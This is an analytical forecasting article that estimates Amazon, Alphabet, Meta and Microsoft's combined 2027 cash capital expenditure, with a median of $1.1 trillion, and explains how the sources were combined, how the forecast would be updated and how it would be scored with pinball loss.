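| Question | How much cash will Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together pay for property and equipment from 1 January to 31 December 2027? |
| Definition | The cash-payment tags in the companies' filings, before subtracting any proceeds from sales. Leases and unpaid equipment don't count |
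| Filings | The 10-K for 2027 from Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. For Microsoft, the 10-K for fiscal 2027 and the 10-Qs for December 2026 and December 2027 |
| Settlement | 15 March 2028, using the figures as first filed |
| If a tag changes | The line for purchases of property and equipment in the cash-flow statement |

Microsoft's fiscal year ends in June, so calculating its total for calendar 2027 takes three filings. The total is the fiscal 2027 figure, minus the six months to December 2026, plus the six months to December 2027.

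Cash is the easiest measure to settle, because all four companies tag it directly and Microsoft's change in lease accounting doesn't affect it. But it leaves out leased data centres, so it is a weaker guide to capacity than Epoch AI's measure. It also doesn't measure AI investment. Goldman Sachs pointed out in August that hyperscaler capex omits private and foreign companies and includes spending unrelated to AI. It estimated worldwide AI investment in 2026 at $1 trillion, when analysts expected the hyperscalers to spend about $800 billion.

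The play-money prediction market Manifold has a question covering the same companies and year, *Google, Amazon, Meta & Microsoft Total Capex for 2027*, but the question has two flaws. It excludes finance leases "unless explicitly included in company guidance", so it would count Microsoft's leases but not Amazon's. Its lowest answer is ">400 Billion", presumably a typo for "<400 Billion", and as written, that answer would be correct for almost any outcome.

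Vague criteria can also distort a probability. In August 2026, FutureSearch's *Will there be a significant pullback in AI capital expenditures* (2026) gave a 13% chance of one by the end of the year. One criterion was delayed or cancelled projects. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had all abandoned data centres after local opposition, so a literal reader could have answered yes while total spending was rising. Part of the 13% therefore reflected the wording rather than the likelihood of lower spending. Another criterion was a cut of at least 15% in two companies' guidance. Reclassifying leases had alone lowered Microsoft's guidance by 8% in July, so a larger accounting change could also have counted towards that criterion.

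A question from the RAND Forecasting Initiative is a better template. It concerned the revenue of five named technology companies and was resolved using their 10-Qs for the second quarter of 2021. The crowd gave only an 11% probability to the two ranges up to $490 billion, and the result fell in neither.

### Putting the inputs on one basis

The first input is an estimate of 2026 spending, as the forecast question defines it. The four companies' guidance adds up to $720–740 billion, but their definitions of spending differ, and Alphabet and Meta will probably finish near the bottom of their ranges.

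| Company | Expected for 2026, on its own definition | Adjustment | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220bn | None | $220bn |
| Alphabet | $196bn | None | $196bn |
| Meta | $135bn | Less $3bn of lease repayments | $132bn |
| Microsoft | $170bn | Less $18bn of leases and unpaid equipment | $152bn |
| Total | $721bn | | $700bn |

Microsoft paid $106 billion in the first nine months. The table assumes its cash payments in the last quarter will be $5–6 billion lower than its headline capex, as in the previous two quarters.

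Most published forecasts for 2027 cover a different group of companies from these four. Applying each forecast's growth rate to the $700 billion makes the forecasts roughly comparable. This works well if the other companies in each forecast grow at about the same rate as these four.

Executives' wording for 2027 adds little at this stage, because the companies could satisfy it just by keeping up their July-to-September rate of spending.

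### Epoch AI's trend

Epoch AI estimates that spending by the five hyperscalers grew 72% a year through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 66–78%. It projects spending of $770 billion in 2026, and another year of growth at the same rate would bring 2027 to about $1.32 trillion.

The projection has been fairly accurate so far. It was $155.1 billion for the first quarter of 2026, and the companies spent $156.1 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). With growth of 72% a year, or about 14.5% a quarter, the projection rises to $178 billion for the second quarter and $203 billion for the third. Fitzgerald counts over $210 billion for the third quarter from four of the five companies, using definitions close to Epoch AI's. If Oracle, the fifth, spent a quarter of its roughly $65 billion for the year, the five together spent about 11% more than projected. The $770 billion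 projection will therefore probably turn out slightly too low.

Applying the 66–78% growth interval to the $700 billion gives $1.16–1.25 trillion for 2027. That range is far too narrow for a forecast, because it reflects only how precisely the past data determine the slope of the line and doesn't allow for the slope to change, as it did when spending fell in 2023.

### Banks, TrendForce and the consensus

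龙's *AI弹药远远还没耗尽！高盛预计2027年科技巨头资本开支规模达1.4万亿美元* gives three figures from Goldman Sachs in June for tech giants' capital spending in 2027. Consensus was then $920 billion, 22% more than in 2026. Goldman's base case was $1.1 trillion, or growth of 45%, which assumes that extra AI investment reaches 2–3% of GDP, as in the railway and car booms. Its high case of $1.4 trillion, or growth of 89%, is closer to a ceiling than a scenario, because the bank derived it from the hyperscalers' own cash flow and how much they could borrow in the investment-grade bond market.

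All three growth rates imply spending of $740–760 billion in 2026, which matches the total for the usual five companies. But the same article describes a rise in Morgan Stanley's tally of 2027 forecasts, from $950 billion to just over $1.1 trillion, as more than 30%, when it is about 16%.

Morgan Stanley's figure of $1.2 trillion for 2027 reached the Chinese press with three different descriptions:

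- In July it covered Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and SpaceX, according to 钛媒体's *大摩：明年五大云厂资本开支1.2万亿美元、2028年1.4万亿美元，算力翻四倍*.
- On 3 August it was the bank's forecast for "global cloud" capex, 30% more than in 2026, in 金融界's *摩根士丹利预计2027年全球云计算资本支出达1.2万亿美元* (2026).
- A week later it was the consensus, and Morgan Stanley thought that spending could reach $1.4 trillion, in 金融界's *摩根士丹利发声，超大规模云厂商资本开支未放缓，2027年增幅预计达29%* (2026).

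Growth of 30% to $1.2 trillion implies about $920 billion in 2026, so the August figure must cover more than four companies. Comparing it directly with the $700 billion would give growth of 71%.

In October TrendForce raised its forecast for 2027 growth in capital spending at nine cloud companies from 50% to 60%, which brings their total to more than $1.5 trillion. 金融界's *2027年全球前九大超大型云端服务供应商资本支出总额有望突破1.5万亿美元* (2026) attributes the revision to more expensive servers, component shortages and suppliers' demands for prepayment. None of these adds computing capacity that year, and the prepayments move cash spending from later years into 2027.

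The most recent input is from 5 November, when the investment bank Jefferies put the consensus for the four companies' 2027 capital expenditure at $1.04 trillion, as reported in 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026). These are exactly the companies the forecast covers, so the figure needs only a 3% reduction to convert it to cash spending.

| Source | Published for 2027 | Growth | Four companies, cash |
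|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's trend | About $1.32tn, five companies | 72% | $1,200bn |
| TrendForce, October | Over $1.5tn, nine companies | 60% | $1,120bn |
| Goldman Sachs base case, June | $1.1tn, apparently five companies | 45% | $1,015bn |
| Consensus, November | $1.04tn, four companies | 44% | $1,010bn |
| Morgan Stanley, August | $1.2tn, a wider group | 30% | $910bn |

Other estimates are harder to convert. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026), for example, covers six companies, and its summary gives no growth rate.

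### Combining sources that share an origin

The five estimates average about $1,050 billion. They aren't independent, because analysts build their forecasts from companies' guidance, TrendForce follows the same companies' orders, and Epoch AI fits a trend to their past spending. If all five companies changed their plans, every estimate would be wrong in the same direction. The average's error is therefore likely to be larger than the 9% or so expected from five independent estimates with a typical error of 20% each.

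Suppose there are n estimates, each with variance s², and the errors of each pair have a correlation of r. The variance of their sum has n terms of s² and n(n − 1) terms of rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

variance of the average = s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

With s at 20%, r at 0.8 and n at 5, the variance of the average is 0.04 × 0.84, and its square root is about 18.3%. The average of these five estimates is about as accurate as the average of 1.2 independent ones, and using a hundred would only reduce the error to about 17.9%.

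The same assumptions explain why forecasters seem to agree. Sources with these errors should differ from one another by only about 9%, because they share most of each error. The five sources in the table have a standard deviation of about 11%. A forecaster who used that 11% as the uncertainty would give a range about half as wide as it should be.

Choosing sources with different origins therefore matters more than collecting many. Morgan Stanley's August figure is largely an older version of the November consensus, and Goldman's base case is almost the same as that consensus. This forecast uses three inputs. The November consensus gets half the weight because it is the newest and matches the question. TrendForce and Epoch AI's trend get a quarter each. TrendForce adds separate evidence on server prices, although its figure includes Chinese companies. Epoch AI's trend has performed best but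 can't reflect shortages. The weighted average is about $1,085 billion.

### The median and the range

Two adjustments bring the median to $1.1 trillion.

| Step | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | | $1,085bn |
| Analysts raise their forecasts again after the next earnings calls | +5% | $1,140bn |
| Shortages of chips and memory, and late buildings | −3% | $1,105bn |

The first adjustment accounts for the recent rise in the consensus. In June the consensus was $920 billion, or about $845 billion without Oracle. The figure for the other four companies rose to $934.5 billion by August, according to I/O Fund, an investment research firm, and to $1.04 trillion by November, an increase of about 11% after each round of results. The consensus has half the weight, so another rise of that size would add about 5% to the forecast.

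A larger correction would be hard to defend, even though consensus has been far too low three years in a row. Analysts may have already corrected much of their mistake, since they now expect more than twice the growth they forecast at the start of 2024 and 2025.

An error of 18% is too small for the range, because that is about how far off companies' own first guidance has been, and they haven't yet issued guidance for 2027. Raising the error to 22% gives an 80% interval of about $830 billion to $1,460 billion. The low end should rise to $860 billion, because companies have already ordered many of the servers and signed many of the construction contracts for 2027. The high end should fall to $1,400 billion, because suppliers can't expand quickly and Goldman's ceiling converts to about $1,320 billion.

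| Percentile | Cash capex in 2027 | Growth on 2026 | Growth needed each quarter, from July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | $860bn | 23% | 1–2% |
| 50th | $1,100bn | 57% | 9% |
| 90th | $1,400bn | 100% | 16% |

The four companies' spending grew by an average of 16–17% a quarter over the past year. If that pace continues, spending will be near the forecast's 90th percentile. The median corresponds to growth slowing to about half that rate.

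Some professional forecasts are close to the 10th percentile. FutureSearch cites a UBS projection that growth will slow to 25% in 2027, which would mean about $875 billion. Jefferies reported that credit spreads, the extra interest that lenders charge companies, had clearly widened. Its columnist Christopher Wood thought the capex race might peak in 2026, or at least pause. S&P Global Ratings expects the six largest hyperscalers to have negative free cash flow in both years, so they will depend on lenders.

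The failure of an earlier forecast of a peak is a reason not to set the 2027 forecast lower. Jander (2025), in *Why Hyperscaler Capex Could Drop in 2026*, predicted a fall of 20–30% "based on historical norms", but spending rose by about 70% or more. A forecast based only on past investment cycles would have been too low by a factor of more than two.

### The forecast in computing capacity

To convert the median into a number of chips, a forecaster needs the share of capex spent on AI servers and the cost per H100-equivalent. TrendForce expects the value of AI servers produced worldwide to grow by more than 90% in 2027, faster than capex at the nine companies it tracks. That suggests servers will take a larger share of capex, but neoclouds are buying many of the extra servers. A reasonable central estimate is 50%, slightly above the middle of the 40–55% range for 2026.

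The cost in 2026 was about $20,300 per H100-equivalent. If chips become 30% more cost-effective and prices rise by another 15%, the cost falls to about $18,000. A 15% rise is plausible because when Morgan Stanley raised its capex forecasts in July, it gave a 20% increase in GPU costs as one reason.

$1,100 billion × 0.50 ÷ $18,000 ≈ 31 million H100-equivalents

That is nearly twice the 2026 figure from the same method, roughly 16 million. Allowing for uncertainty in all three terms gives an 80% interval of about 22–43 million. As a test, the method can be applied to 2025, when the four companies spent $413 billion. With a 50% share and a cost of $23,000, it gives 9.0 million. Later estimates add up to about 8.7 million, although errors for individual companies cancel out in that total.

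At Foxconn's estimate of $32 billion of computing equipment per gigawatt, $550 billion of AI servers would fill about 17 gigawatts. Morgan Stanley forecasts much faster growth, with its five companies going from about 30 gigawatts in 2025 to about 120 in 2028, an average of 30 added each year. Part of the gap comes from SpaceX, and the rest may come from leased sites and ordinary cloud servers. If Morgan Stanley counts only AI servers that the companies buy themselves, either the 17-gigawatt estimate is too low or Morgan Stanley's forecast growth is too high.

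Some of the capacity bought in 2027 won't run until 2028.

### Prediction markets and expert surveys

Prediction markets have been of little help on capex. The Manifold question on 2027 gave a 23% chance to a total above $800 billion, and its odds imply a median of roughly $690 billion, slightly less than the four will spend in 2026. But only three people had traded on it, and its description mentions 2026 plans of $650 billion, so the odds may be out of date. Manifold's *Will combined 2026 AI capex from {AWS, Azure, GCP, Meta, Oracle} exceed $300B?* had one trader and stood at 83% in May 2026, when the correct probability was close to 100% because guidance was more than twice the threshold.

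Large surveys are more useful, though they cover capacity instead of dollars. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) to forecast the capacity of the world's hyperscale data centres at the end of 2030. Only sites of at least 100 megawatts counted, and these had a combined capacity of 36 gigawatts in 2024. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the median forecasts.

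| Group | Capacity at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| Experts | 92 GW |
| Superforecasters | 86 GW |
| General public | 83 GW |

Those forecasts now look low, even though the three groups agreed closely. Morgan Stanley expects five companies alone to pass the experts' figure by 2028, although it may count capacity differently. The survey closed before the companies gave their 2026 guidance, so the panel didn't know how much spending was about to rise.

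### What would move the forecast in January and February

The companies will report their last quarter of 2026 in late January and February, and Alphabet, Amazon and Meta will probably give their first figures for 2027. Deciding in advance how much to adjust the forecast in response makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome number.

Guidance should count for much more than the current forecast. Weighting January consensus and first guidance by the inverse of their squared average errors, 0.31 and 0.18, gives guidance about three quarters of the weight:

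new median = 0.25 × old median + 0.75 × (1.06 × guidance)

The 1.06 corrects for companies' past errors, and the guidance has to be in cash terms. The median does not change if guidance totals about $1,070 billion on the companies' own definitions. The next table divides that total among the companies in proportion to the August consensus for each.

| Company | 2027 midpoint that leaves the forecast unchanged | Growth on expected 2026 spending |
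|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $325bn | 66% |
| Amazon | $295bn | 34% |
| Microsoft | $240bn | 41% |
| Meta | $210bn | 56% |

Each $10 billion above or below these figures moves the median by about $8 billion. If Amazon guides to $345 billion, for example, the median rises by about $40 billion.

The first company to report also provides information about the others. If its guidance is 10% above its figure in the table, a correlation of 0.8 would justify expecting the others to exceed their figures by 8%. Since that correlation is an assumption, 5% is safer. The forecaster should drop this adjustment for each company once it reports, to avoid counting the same news twice.

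Microsoft may not give a calendar-year figure in January, since in 2026 it waited until April. If it doesn't, its guidance for January to March is the best substitute, and about $55 billion would be consistent with the table. The other amounts here are judgements.

| News | Change to the median | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft guides $5bn above or below $55bn for the quarter | $10bn up or down | None |
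| Late deliveries move 2026 spending into 2027 | Add the delayed amount | Move the capacity too |
| A company attributes an increase to higher prices | Follow the guidance | Leave the capacity forecast unchanged |
| A company reclassifies leases | None | Convert its guidance to cash again |
| A company guides below its 2026 spending | Follow the guidance | Lower the 10th percentile by a further $50bn |
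| One of the four postpones a large bond sale for lack of buyers | None | Lower the 10th percentile by $50bn |

A large move would not be unusual. On 6 February, Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026) put the four companies' combined forecasts at about $650 billion. A few weeks earlier, analysts had expected about $540 billion from a similar group. The range should narrow only slightly after the calls, from an error of 22% to about 18%, because first guidance has been wrong by about 18%.

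### Scoring the forecast

Checking whether the outcome fell inside the range is a poor test, since anyone can pass it with a range wide enough. A quantile score, also called pinball loss, penalizes ranges that are too wide as well as those that are too narrow. For a percentile p, written as a fraction, the penalty is:

- p × (outcome − forecast) if the outcome is higher than the forecast
- (1 − p) × (forecast − outcome) if it is lower

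The forecast's 90th percentile is $1,400 billion. If the companies spend $1,250 billion, the penalty is 0.1 × 150, or 15. If they spend $1,500 billion, it is 0.9 × 100, or 90. The second miss is smaller, but its penalty is six times as large because the forecaster gave only a 10% chance to any total above $1,400 billion.

Raising the forecast by $1 billion adds (1 − p) to the penalty if the outcome is lower and subtracts p if it is higher. These changes cancel on average when the chance of a lower outcome is exactly p, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their true estimate of that percentile.

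The next table compares the full forecast with an overconfident one that has the same median, supposing that the companies spend $1,250 billion.

| Percentile | This forecast | Penalty | Overconfident forecast | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | $860bn | 39 | $1,050bn | 20 |
| 50th | $1,100bn | 75 | $1,100bn | 75 |
| 90th | $1,400bn | 15 | $1,150bn | 90 |
| Total | | 129 | | 185 |

Lower scores are better, so the wider forecast wins. If spending came to $1,110 billion, the overconfident forecast would win, scoring 15 to the wider one's 59. One year's scores can't separate skill from luck, which takes scores from many questions. To compare years with very different spending, the forecaster can use logarithms of the dollar amounts.

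A single year's result is more useful when the forecast is compared with a simple benchmark. If 2027 spending is $1,250 billion, the median's penalty would be 75, compared with 120 for the November consensus and 25 for Epoch AI's trend. The extra work would have improved on the consensus but done worse than extending the trend.

The forecaster should save each version with its date and score them all, so that a bad forecast from December 2026 still counts after a good update in October 2027. The forecaster should also score the separate forecasts for each company, the server share and the cost per H100-equivalent, because the total can be accurate even when these have large errors, as happened in the AI 2027 forecast.
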